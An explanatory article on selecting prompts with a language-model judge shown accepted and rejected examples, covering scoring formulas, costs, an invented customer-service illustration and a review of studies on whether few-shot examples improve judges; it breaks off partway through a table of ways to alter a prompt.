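# Choosing prompts with an LLM judge shown accepted and rejected examples

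## How a judge with accepted and rejected examples chooses a prompt

Prompt selection with a language-model judge is a way to improve a language model's output without retraining the model. A user prepares several versions of the instructions for a task. A judge model, whose own prompt includes a few examples each of accepted and rejected work, scores each version, and the user adopts the one with the highest score. Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this procedure separately, so any assessment of the whole has to combine results from those experiments.

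### Basic concepts

A large language model takes in a query and a prompt as text and writes an answer. The query is the user's question or task input, such as the transcript of a phone call. The prompt is the instruction that accompanies it, such as "Summarise this call in three sentences". *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025) notes that small changes in a prompt's wording can raise or lower performance. For that reason, *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats prompt design as a search in which an algorithm tries candidate prompts and adapts them using feedback on their performance.

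A reward model can supply that feedback. It is anything that gives a candidate a number meant to represent how much people would prefer it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) defines it as a function from an input and a response to a real number. Developers usually train one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it on people's comparisons of answers, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets) until its answers score well. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", because the score may not match what people prefer.

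A judge does the same job as a trained verifier, but without the training. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) distinguishes a trained verifier, which developers fine-tune on correct and incorrect solutions, from a judge, which is a general model instructed to assess candidates. A judge can work pointwise, scoring each candidate alone, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. The two modes do not always agree. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that a judge may rate one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them side by side. Pointwise scoring is the simpler starting point because it gives every candidate its own score.

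Few-shot examples are a handful of worked cases in a model's input, from which the model can pick up a pattern without changing its weights. In a judge's instructions, each case is a candidate labeled accepted or rejected. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes several studies in which researchers put human assessments into the instructions this way, hoping the judge would adopt the human standard.

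Best-of-N selection combines these pieces by producing N candidates, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. The candidates may be answers or prompts. In both cases, selection leaves the underlying model unchanged, which Lambert stresses about best-of-N in general.

### Why select instead of retraining

Retraining is often unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned model also stops working when OpenAI retires its base model, and the minimum notice for generally available models is normally six months. The examples and candidate prompts can still be used with a new model, but the prompt may have to be chosen again. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) point out in *Query-Dependent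 Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* that different models can do best with different prompts.

Another reason to use a judge rather than train a reward model is a shortage of labels. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often models could tell which of two robot videos showed more progress on a task. A reward model trained on about 45,000 episodes was right 81.4% of the time, and one trained on about a million comparisons was right 78.8% of the time. Qwen 3.6 35B, a general model not trained for the purpose, was right 87.4% of the time, but this took a refined way of reading off the score and eight repeated judgments. When the researchers asked it for a plain whole-number rating, it was right 70.8% of the time, well below both trained models. Lambert adds that judges tend to trail trained reward models on the standard tests of reward models.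 Training may well be the better choice with thousands of labels, but it is hardly possible with a dozen, which a judge can still use.

Preferences also differ between users and change over time, so fine-tuning has to be repeated. *LLMdoctor* (2026) gives this as a reason to steer models at inference time. *REAR* (2026) also aligns models at inference time, partly through best-of-N, to avoid further training. With a judge shown examples, a change in preferences means replacing some examples and running the selection again.

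### The procedure step by step

The first step is to collect accepted examples, such as summaries that staff sent out unedited, answers that customers rated well, or prompts with a good record. The examples must be the same kind of thing the judge will score, so a judge of answers needs example answers, each with its query, and a judge of prompts needs example prompts. Records of prompts are easier to get than one might expect. Sun and colleagues observe that anyone who benchmarks K prompts on n queries with known solutions ends up with n × K query-prompt pairs, each marked as a success or failure.

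Such records also contain rejected examples. When real failures are scarce, one can make rejected examples by altering successful ones so that they should fail.

The judge's instructions come next. They state the task and the criteria, present the labelled examples and the candidate, and specify the form of the verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known instruction from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, in which the judge compares two answers on criteria of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must not let the order or length of the answers or the names of the assistants influence it, and must give a short explanation followed by a verdict in a set format. The MT-Bench instruction contains no labelled examples; the procedure described here would insert them between the criteria and the candidate.

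Candidate prompts can come from people or from a model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a model edits a few seed prompts into a varied pool, the weaker ones are discarded after an evaluation, and the model writes new prompts similar to those that remain. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini received the current prompt and the training examples it had got wrong, and proposed revisions for up to three rounds. It is sensible to include the prompt already in use among the candidates, so that it can still be chosen.

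The judge then scores every candidate and the highest score wins, with some rule, fixed beforehand, for ties.

The winning prompt still needs a final check on queries that were not used to choose it. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, and the prompt may happen to suit the queries used to score it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* therefore kept three sets of data apart: training examples for revising prompts, a validation set for selecting one, and a test set for the final evaluation. The final check should also use something other than the judge, such as people's verdicts or known correct answers, because the same judge would repeat its errors.

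### Two forms of the score

The judge can assess the prompt itself or the answers that the prompt leads to.

When it assesses the prompt, it reads only the prompt and a query, and nobody runs the prompt at all. The score is the probability that the judge's verdict is "accept". A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the position of the verdict one can read off the probabilities of the two permitted words and compute

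score(p, q) = P(accept) / [P(accept) + P(reject)]

for a prompt p and a query q. If "accept" has probability 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use this formula with YES and NO, adding up all the tokens that can express each verdict. Their judges, three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, assessed solutions to mathematics problems, so the experiment concerns the formula and not the judging of unrun prompts. The advantage of the formula over the bare verdict is easy to see: scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both come out as "accept", and a bare verdict leaves many candidates tied.

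Not every judge allows this. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that OpenAI provides no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, that Anthropic has never provided any, and that Google provides them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none.

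When a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the probability of the verdict token reveals little about how close the decision was. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the written reasoning already contains the decision, and the token only repeats it. Forcing an immediate one-letter verdict did not solve the problem in that study, because the most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, not the other verdicts. A workable substitute for the token probability is to run the judge several times, with some randomness in its output, and use the share of "accept" verdicts as the score.

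When the judge assesses answers, someone first runs each prompt on m queries. The judge scores each answer, and the prompt's score is the average:

score(p) = [J(q₁, a₁) + J(q₂, a₂) + … + J(qₘ, aₘ)] / m

Here aᵢ is the answer that prompt p produces for query qᵢ, and J is the judge's score for it. J can again be the probability of "accept", or it can be a rating on a scale. Kwok and colleagues refine the rating by averaging all the points on the scale, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the score is 4.4 instead of 4.

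Picking a winner for a single query depends only on the order of the judge's scores, and Gulati and Wunder note that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the selection unchanged. Averaging across queries also depends on the distances between scores, so one very low score can outweigh several narrow wins. Whether it should do so depends on whether the judge's scores reflect real differences in quality.

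### One prompt for the task, or one for each query

Sun and colleagues separate two goals that are easy to confuse. The usual goal is one prompt for a whole task, the prompt with the highest average quality over all queries. The other is to choose afresh for each query. If r(p, q) is the true quality of the answer that prompt p produces for query q, then

average over q of [max over p of r(p, q)] ≥ max over p of [average over q of r(p, q)].

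The left side is what a perfect choice for every query achieves and the right side is what the best single prompt achieves, so choosing per query can never be worse. But this guarantee applies to true quality, which a judge only estimates. Choosing one prompt for the whole task uses m scores per prompt, whose random errors partly cancel, while choosing for one query may use only one score per prompt. If the judge is noisy enough, the single prompt performs better.

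The two goals also require different numbers of model calls, listed below for N candidate prompts, m queries, and one judgment per item.

| What the judge assesses | One prompt for the task (paid once) | One prompt per query (paid for every query) |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, without running it | N × m judge calls | N judge calls, then 1 run of the winner |
| The answers | N × m runs and N × m judge calls | N runs and N judge calls |

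For 20 prompts and 50 queries, choosing one prompt for the whole task takes 1,000 calls if the judge reads prompts and 2,000 if it reads answers. Choosing a prompt for each query takes 21 or 40 calls per query, respectively, compared with one for a fixed prompt. Running the prompts can be inexpensive. In 2023, Sun and colleagues estimated that running one prompt on 10,000 arithmetic queries with GPT-3.5-turbo cost about one dollar, but they worried about the cost of searching through very many prompts. The labelled examples also make each judge call more expensive by lengthening its input.

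Repeating each judgment K times multiplies the judge calls by K. When Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the successful attempt at a task outscored the failed one in 74.7% of pairs with one judgment and 77.5% with sixteen. Comparing every pair of candidates can take even more calls, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs for a single query.

### An illustration with invented numbers

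An online shop wants short summaries of its customer-service chats for the next agent who handles the case. Its staff collect two summaries they were happy with, then edit a copy of each to make it worse.

- Accepted: "Kettle arrived cracked. Replacement ordered, due 14 May. Customer will post the old one back."
- Accepted: "Customer paid twice for March. Agent refunded £18. Nothing outstanding."
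- Rejected: "Kettle arrived cracked. Agent apologised and customer was satisfied."
- Rejected: "Customer paid twice for March. Agent refunded £81. Nothing outstanding."

The judge sees each summary next to the original chat. One rejected summary omits the replacement and its date, and the other gets the sum wrong. The shop has four candidate prompts, including A, which it uses now.

- A: "Summarise this chat."
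- B: "Summarise this chat in three sentences: the problem, what the agent did, what remains to be done."
- C: "Summarise this chat in detail, in a warm and professional tone."
- D: "List the problem, order number, amount, next step and date. Write 'none' for anything missing."

The shop runs every prompt on five chats, and the judge gives each of the 20 summaries a probability of acceptance.

| Prompt | Late parcel | Double charge | Broken lamp | Forgotten password | Cancelled order | Average |
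|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

B wins with an average of 0.77, although D has the top score on three of the five chats. D loses because of the forgotten-password chat, where its summary is mostly a column of the word "none". Without that chat, D would win with an average of 0.81 to B's 0.75. Five chats is a small sample, and *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* warns that small random samples often fail to represent the task, which makes the evaluation unreliable.

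The selection took 20 runs and 20 judge calls. If the shop had used accepted and rejected prompts as its examples and judged the four candidates without running them, it would have needed only the 20 judge calls. Suppose the averages had then been 0.35 for A, 0.72 for B, 0.58 for C and 0.78 for D. D would have won because its text asks for the right facts. To mark it down, the judge would have had to predict the column of "none".

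If the shop chose a prompt for each chat, it would use D for the first three and B for the last two, for an average of 0.83. Part of the gain over 0.77 may be noise, since a gap such as 0.85 against 0.80 comes from judging each summary only once. The shop chooses B for all chats. As a final check, a team leader reads summaries of 20 new chats without knowing which prompt produced them, and accepts 15 of B's and 9 of A's, so the shop replaces A with B.

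### Three conditions for success

A judge can only choose a good prompt if the candidates include one. If all four of the shop's prompts led to summaries that left out the refund, no judge could help. Kwok and colleagues measured how much selection could help in a related setting, where the candidates were attempts at a task instead of prompts and the judge had no labelled examples. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single attempts. A perfect choice among five attempts per task would have raised this to 92.1%, so selection could add at most nine points.

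The judge must also be able to tell the good candidate from the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing among those five attempts, reached 86.5%, recovering 3.4 of the nine points, or 38%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the same judge chose among three attempts by three different models. Its choices scored 78.2%, compared with 76.1% for random choice and 84.4% for perfect choice, so it recovered 25% of the possible gain. Its score was only 1.4 points better than using the strongest of the three models every time. Lambert recommends a test for a closely related method, training a model on its own best-scoring answers, and the test carries over directly to prompts. The test is to train on randomly picked answers as well. If the best-scoring answers do no better, either the reward model or the pool of answers offers no useful signal.

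Finally, selection must not reward the judge's mistakes. A judge that favours long, friendly text would have chosen prompt C for the shop and given it high scores. Asking the judge again does not help much because, as Kwok and colleagues point out, repeated judgments average out random error but not consistent bias. Adding candidates can make matters worse, since each new one is another chance to find something the judge overrates. True quality may then fall while the score rises (over-optimisation). The examples can also cause the mistake. If every accepted summary happens to be short and every rejected one long, the judge may learn to prefer short summaries, and it will then choose the prompt with the shortest answers whether or not they mention the refund.

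## Whether labelled examples make a judge more accurate

Labelled examples are only worth including if they improve the judge's verdicts. The direct test is to run one judge on the same candidates with and without the examples, and compare both sets of verdicts with people's judgments or known correct answers. The judges in the experiments below assessed answers, game moves or negotiations rather than prompts, so the experiments test the judge but not the choice of prompts.

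### Origins in a bargaining game

The idea of using a general language model as the reward, with a few labelled examples in its instructions, goes back to *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The researchers began with the Ultimatum Game, in which a Proposer offers to split a sum of money and a Responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the Responder rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject offers they find unfair, but they differ in which offers they consider unfair. A student might reject anything below 30%, and a wealthier person anything below 60%. The researchers wanted a software agent to play the Responder as a particular user would, without the user stating an exact percentage.

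The prompt for GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) contained ten proposed splits, each with the Responder's action and a "yes" or "no" for whether that action was desirable. The prompt did not state the user's rule. GPT-3 then labelled 50 new proposals, and the agent received those labels as its reward during reinforcement learning. Training changed the agent's weights, not GPT-3's. Selection instead uses the reward to pick a finished candidate, but the judge's task is the same.

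With ten examples, GPT-3 labelled the proposals about as accurately as a supervised model trained on the same ten. Kwon and colleagues were not surprised, because ten cases are enough to learn a simple cut-off. With only one example, GPT-3 stayed accurate if a short explanation followed it, whereas the supervised model, which could not read explanations, got worse. When the researchers removed the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy dropped by 31.67% on average, and the accuracy of the agents trained on its labels by 28.8%.

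In a harder experiment, the user wanted an agent that negotiated over books, hats and balls in a certain style, such as stubborn (it keeps repeating the same proposal) or competitive (it ends up with more points than its partner). GPT-3's prompt contained three example negotiations, each labelled yes or no with a short explanation. GPT-3 then labelled new negotiations with an average accuracy of 90%, compared with 50% for a supervised model trained on the same three examples. The supervised model would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3's accuracy.

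These comparisons show that a language model gets more out of a few examples than a model trained from scratch. How much the examples added is unknown, because GPT-3 was not tested on these two tasks without them. It could hardly have done the Ultimatum Game task without examples, since nothing else in its instructions indicated whether the user's limit was 30% or 60%. By contrast, a judge of ordinary answers, such as summaries, already has some standard for a good one, which the examples have to correct.

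### The same judge with and without examples

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki et al., 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering 29 grading tasks, including the coherence of summaries, the quality of translations and the seriousness of medical questions. Three models graded first without examples, then with one example of each possible grade, chosen from cases on which the human evaluators had agreed. With the examples, average agreement with people rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude-3 Sonnet and 1.14 for Mixtral 8x7B, but fell by 1.4 for Llama-3 70B.

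These average changes are small, but agreement on some individual tasks changed greatly. Mixtral's agreement with people on the factual consistency of summaries fell from 69% to 12%, while its agreement on the coherence of one set of reasoning answers rose from 39% to 86%. For Claude, 15 tasks improved, 13 got worse and one stayed the same. Its average would have fallen by about 0.3 points without one task, the fluency of summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%.

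Smaller open models gave equally inconsistent results when they had to choose the better of two answers. Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, tested two models of about 7 billion parameters on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with no examples and with eight. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 72.0% to 74.6% with the examples, while LLaVA-OneVision dropped from 57.9% to 50.7%, which is close to guessing. On a version of the test with images, LLaVA-OneVision instead gained 3.5 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost 0.9.

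*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to best-of-N selection. A judge picked the best of five answers to each query, with or without a few correctly answered queries in its instructions. Across seven reasoning tests, the examples lowered the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.2% to 61.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 70.2% to 69.9% for GPT-4o, but raised it from 46.8% to 47.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. All the examples were correct solutions, so the experiment tested only accepted examples.

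The most recent judges in these comparisons are those of Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 queries from RewardBench 2, each with one correct and three incorrect answers. The judge rated every answer from 1 to 10 on its own, and it succeeded only if the correct answer had the single highest score. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode switched off, succeeded on 71.7% of the queries. The researchers then tried to improve on this in several ways:

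- Showing the judge one other query with an answer and its score (they call this calibration) raised accuracy to between 72.4% and 73.8%, depending on the kind of example.
- Adding one sentence of criteria for the type of task raised it to 74.7%. For mathematics, the sentence told the judge to check that the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate.
- Averaging eight ratings per answer raised it to 81.5%.
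- Averaging eight ratings and adding the criteria raised it to 83.6%.

With eight ratings averaged, adding a calibration example raised accuracy only from 81.5% to 81.7%. When the researchers used one with both the criteria and averaging, accuracy was 82.6%, slightly lower than without the example. The criteria add only a few words to each call.

| Study | Judge | Examples added | Change in accuracy, in points |
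|---|---|---|---|
| van den Burg and colleagues | Claude-3 Sonnet | One per grade | +0.8 |
| van den Burg and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | One per grade | +1.1 |
| van den Burg and colleagues | Llama-3 70B | One per grade | −1.4 |
| Chai and colleagues, text only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Eight | +2.6 |
| Chai and colleagues, text only | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Eight | −7.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | A few, all correct | −0.6 |
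| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | A few, all correct | −0.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | A few, all correct | +0.4 |
| Lail and Markham | GPT-5.4, one rating | One, with a score | +0.7 to +2.1 |

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators*, found that many examples can make a judge more consistent, but their results leave open whether its ratings became more accurate. They asked GPT-4o to rate answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of the ratings changed when they ran the judge again. They then gave it up to 128 examples, each a problem and an answer with a rating and a written reason, and the ratings became more consistent as they added examples. A model had generated the ratings and reasons earlier, without seeing any examples. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, for instance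 if it gives every answer a 7. Song and colleagues also checked the quality of the evaluations, but they did so by asking GPT-4o which of two evaluations was better.

### Other ways to use the same examples

If adding labelled examples to the judge's instructions barely changes its grades, the examples may still be useful in another way.

The simplest way to use labelled examples is to correct the judge's grades afterwards. Van den Burg and colleagues had the judge grade some cases that people had also graded, then fitted a table of numbers that converts each of the judge's grades into the human grade that usually goes with it. In the medical task, a nurse had labelled many questions "not medical" that the models labelled "non-serious". Correcting for this difference raised agreement from between 5% and 11% to between 68% and 80%. Across all 29 tasks, agreement rose by an average of 142%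 relative to its initial level, though tasks with very low initial agreement push this average up. Most tasks used about 100 labelled cases for the fit, but one or two per grade helped a great deal in the medical task.

However, the correction is less useful for selection than one might expect from these figures, because only the order of the candidates matters. The table cannot break a tie between two candidates with the same grade, and correcting a judge that grades every candidate too high does not change their order.

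#### Scoring by probability: ReFeri

Lee and colleagues propose a method called ReFeri, which asks for no verdict at all. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to texts. The examples are queries with correct answers, and the method has no place for rejected ones. If y is a candidate answer with its query, and X is the set of examples, Bayes' rule gives

log P(y) = log P(y | X) − [log P(X | y) − log P(X)].

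The first term on the right is the forward score, which is the probability of the candidate when the examples come before it. The bracketed term is the backward score. To compute it, the method replaces each example in turn with the candidate, keeps the others, and measures how much this changes the probability of the replaced example's known answer. The selection score is the forward score minus the backward score, and the final version also includes the candidate's probability without examples.

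This derivation is odd because, if a model's probabilities were exact, the two sides of the equation would be equal and the examples would cancel out. The examples can help only because the estimates are inexact, and Lee and colleagues argue that the estimates on the right are more reliable. The minus sign is also surprising, because it lowers the score of a candidate that makes the known answers more probable, even though they describe the backward score as a check that the candidate is consistent with the examples.

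ReFeri still raised average accuracy from 61.0% for a random choice to 63.6% when choosing among five GPT-4o-mini answers per query. Choosing by each answer's plain probability, with no examples in the score, reached 63.2%, so the forward and backward scores, which use the examples, added only 0.4 points.

#### Steering the judge from inside

Activation Reward Models, a method developed by Chai and colleagues, puts information from the labelled examples into the model's internal signals. A language model contains many attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. The method runs the labelled examples through the model and averages each head's output at the last position over the examples. It then searches for the heads where inserting these averages most improves the verdicts. For a new answer, it replaces those heads' outputs with the stored averages, prompts the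 model to say whether the answer meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

The method changes no weights, but it still involves some fitting, because the search for the right heads takes 600 optimisation steps. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out judges available only through a company's interface. On the text version of RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL reached 77.2% this way with up to 130 examples, compared with 74.6% with eight examples in the instructions and 73.6% after light fine-tuning on 130 examples. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Chai and colleagues add that the method withstands errors in the examples.

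#### Training a model to adapt from examples

A general model has had no special training in working out one person's taste from a few choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains small models to do this, using the choices of many people. Given some choices by a new person, the trained model predicts that person's next choice without changes to its weights.

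They also ask whether accepted and rejected labels are enough for this. In their mathematical model, d is the difference between the features of two answers, θ describes the person's taste, and z is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chose. The strength of the preference is d·θ, but the average label is

E[z] = tanh(d·θ / 2),

a curve that flattens out, so a strong preference and a very strong one produce almost the same labels. The authors prove that a simplified one-layer model, which multiplies a summary of the examples by a fixed matrix, cannot undo this curve for every possible person, even with unlimited examples. Decision time helps because people choose faster when their preference is strong. If t is the time taken, the model gives E[z] / E[t] = 2 d·θ, a straight line that a fixed matrix can handle.

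In a simulation with a new kind of person, a trained GPT-2 predicted 69.4% of choices correctly from labels alone and 87.5% with decision times. For real choices between foods, with 16 examples from people not used in training, the figures were 63.1% and 70.5%. The paper's claim that adaptation from labels alone is "fundamentally impossible" goes further than its proof. In the same setting, ordinary logistic regression can recover θ from enough varied choices, because how often a person makes each choice shows how strong the preference is. The fixed matrix is the obstacle, and the theorem does not show that a large general judge has the same limitation.

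#### Writing the labels into the weights

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) challenges the use of examples in the instructions more directly. It studied personal reward models, which receive pairs of answers, one that a user accepted and one that the user rejected, and then score new answers for that user. The researchers swapped the accepted and rejected labels in these pairs and changed nothing else. The swapped labels describe someone with the opposite taste, so many predictions should have reversed. But on average, 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

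On one dataset, examples raised accuracy during training from 48% to 97%, so the models had not simply ignored them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models used the text of the examples but mostly missed which answer the user had preferred. They suspect the models took shortcuts, such as picking up on the user's earlier questions. Simple changes to the instructions did not help.

Their alternative is test-time training, which changes a small part of the model for each user while the model is in use. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the internal signals at the end of an accepted and a rejected answer, and let v be a direction that the model associates with high reward. For each pair, the method updates a weight matrix W by

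W ← W + η v(k⁺)ᵀ − η v(k⁻)ᵀ,

where η sets the size of the step. New answers that resemble the accepted ones then score higher, and those that resemble the rejected ones score lower. Swapping the labels reverses the update, so they cannot go unused. The examples no longer need to be in the input afterwards. The method beat existing ones by up to 5.85 percentage points.

The label-swapping result does not transfer directly to a general judge, because the researchers had trained their reward models with examples in the input, and that training may have taught the shortcut. By contrast, GPT-3's verdicts clearly depended on the labels in an experiment by Kwon and colleagues, perhaps because each label came with an explanation. Ten users each picked three negotiations, labelled them for a style of their choice and explained their labels. Agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts scored 3.72 out of 5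 for matching the style, but only 1.56 when Kwon and colleagues flipped the yes and no labels.

The methods differ in how much training they need:

| Method | Where the examples go | What training or fitting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with examples | In the instructions | Nothing |
| Corrected grades (van den Burg and colleagues) | Into a translation table | The table only, not the judge |
| ReFeri (Lee and colleagues) | In the text whose probability the model estimates | No weights |
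| Activation Reward Models (Chai and colleagues) | Into stored internal signals | No weights, but a search selects the attention heads |
| In-context reward adaptation (Sun, Xu and Wei) | In the input, as numbers | The whole model beforehand, nothing for a new person |
| Test-time training (Wang and colleagues) | Into the weights | The model beforehand, then some weights for each user |

Only the first three work without training a model or needing access to its internals. ReFeri still needs token probabilities, but these can come from a small open model even if a closed model wrote the answers.

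### Which examples, how many and in what order

Few experiments separate the effect of accepted examples from that of rejected ones. Lail and Markham ran one as part of their calibration tests. With a single rating per answer, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72.4% of queries after seeing a correct answer and on 73.8% after seeing an incorrect one. With one of each, it succeeded on about 73%, a figure inferred from the results for the five types of task. An example from a different type of task gave 72.4%, the same as a correct answer from the matching type. Lail and Markham suggest that a known bad answer may be easier to compare against. But each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the experiment does not settle which kind of example is better.

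Another reason for caution is that the score shown with each example came from a model's own rating, not from a person. If the model had overrated an incorrect answer, the judge would have seen that answer with a high score and nothing in the instructions to indicate that it was wrong. Examples labelled only "accepted" or "rejected" could therefore have a different effect.

Two other sets of results suggest that most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first dozen examples, though neither comes from a judge that reads examples in its instructions. In tests by Chai and colleagues, Activation Reward Models scored 76.1% with 12 examples, 76.0% with 40 and 77.2% with 130. Sun, Xu and Wei's models, which predicted food choices from labels alone, were right 58.1% of the time with four examples from a new person, 62.5% with eight and 63.1% with 16.

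Song and colleagues say that results depend on which examples a judge sees and in what order. They drew new examples at random for each answer they tested, which evens out the effect but doesn't measure it. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with three random sets of examples, and ReFeri's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions ranged from 41.4% to 46.0%. Part of this variation came from the answers, because GPT-4o-mini had used the same examples to write them.

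The balance between accepted and rejected examples has had the least attention. Lail and Markham never showed more than one of each. Kwon and colleagues made sure their three negotiations did not all have the same label, but did not report trying other mixtures. There is therefore no good evidence for a rule such as "three accepted and three rejected", and any such rule is a guess that needs checking.

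### Why the results differ

Perhaps examples help when the line between good and bad is simple and fail when it is complicated. The Ultimatum Game fits this explanation well because one number separates the accepted offers from the rejected ones. Chai and colleagues argue similarly that a judge can learn what counts as a safe answer from a few examples, but can learn little about the rest of mathematics from a few problems. Their results support this only in part. With images, their method improved verdicts on safety by far more than those on mathematics, but on the text version of RewardBench, it improved Qwen2.5-VL's verdicts on safety by 2 points and on reasoning by 8. Simplicity also doesn't explain why a single example per grade could ruin Mixtral's assessment of factual consistency, which is not an especially complicated idea.

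Another possibility is that many examples give the judge no new information. This fits the calibration experiment by Lail and Markham, where the examples were labelled with a model's own scores. Such an example can make the judge use its scale more evenly, but it cannot correct a mistaken standard. That would explain why an example from an unrelated type of task worked as well as one from the right type, and why the benefit disappeared once the researchers averaged eight ratings, which also reduces random variation.

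The experiment by Lee and colleagues offers some support too. In one of their seven tests, the model has to assign people to teams, and examples had improved the models' own answers by about 20 points. Examples also improved all three judges' choices on this test, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. On the graduate-level science questions, examples had made little difference to the two GPT models' own answers, and they made all three judges worse. The tests had only about 200 to 250 questions each, so these differences amount to a few answers.

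However, examples can give a judge new information and still barely improve its accuracy. The nurse used "not medical" in a way the models could not have guessed, and an example of each label showed them this use. With those examples, Claude-3 Sonnet's agreement with the nurse rose only from 5.6% to 8.6%. The translation table fitted to the same nurse's labels raised agreement to about 80%, so the difference between Claude's labels and the nurse's was regular and easy to describe, but Claude did not work it out from one example per label.

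Such examples may not include a reason for the label. A summary can be rejected because it is too short, too formal or wrong about the refund, and the label doesn't show which. Ten labelled summaries therefore leave many explanations open, whereas ten labelled offers narrow down a limit on a split of money. The evidence is strongest on the value of giving reasons. GPT-3's accuracy fell by almost a third when Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation from a single example, and when they varied the instructions for the stubborn negotiator, the quality of the explanations mattered most. Lail and Markham's one-sentence criteria are not examples, but they also state what matters, and they still added about two points when a calibration example no longer did.

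Song and colleagues found that consistency rose with the number of examples that included reasons, but hardly at all with the number that did not. The examples without reasons also had no ratings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a reason from that of a rating. They were only problems with answers, followed by a few fully rated cases. The comparison does show that unrated examples are of little use.

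For the online shop, this means writing "rejected: leaves out the replacement and its date" instead of just "rejected", and stating in the criteria that a summary must include every outstanding action. The shop should also keep some labelled summaries out of the instructions and test the judge on them with and without the examples. Fifty held-out summaries are too few to detect a gain of one or two points, since Lail and Markham had a margin of error of about two points even with more than 1,700 queries. They are plenty to detect a drop as large as Mixtral's, from 69% to 12%.

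## Making rejected examples by altering successful prompts

Rejected prompts are harder to collect than accepted ones. People keep and reuse prompts that work but tend to overwrite those that fail, often without noting what went wrong. A team that has benchmarked many prompts has a record of its failures, as Sun and colleagues pointed out, but someone who has written one good prompt for one task does not.

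A judge shown only accepted examples has little to compare a candidate with. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), which used language models to score interview answers, found that examples from only one end of the scale made the scores worse. High-scoring examples reinforced the models' tendency to overestimate, and low-scoring ones didn't show what a very good answer looked like. One low, one medium and one high example worked best. With four or more, the predicted scores drifted towards the score of the last example.

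When rejected examples are missing, altering a successful prompt is an easy way to make them. The two versions share most of their wording, so a judge can see from the pair which difference matters.

### Four ways to alter one prompt

The online shop adopted prompt B for its notes to the next agent: "Summarise this chat in three sentences: the problem, what the agent did, what remains to be done." The table shows four ways to make this prompt worse.

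| Alteration | Altered prompt | Expected failure | What the pair can teach a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a constraint | "Summarise this chat in three sentences: the problem and what the agent did." | The note omits a replacement that is still due | Outstanding actions are essential |
| Change a detail | "Summarise this chat in three sentences: the problem, what the customer asked for, what remains to be done." | The next agent cannot tell what a colleague has already done | The agent's actions matter more than the customer's requests |
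| Add a contradiction | Prompt B, followed by "Quote every message in full." | The note is very long, or ignores one of the instructions | A model must be able to follow all the instructions at once |
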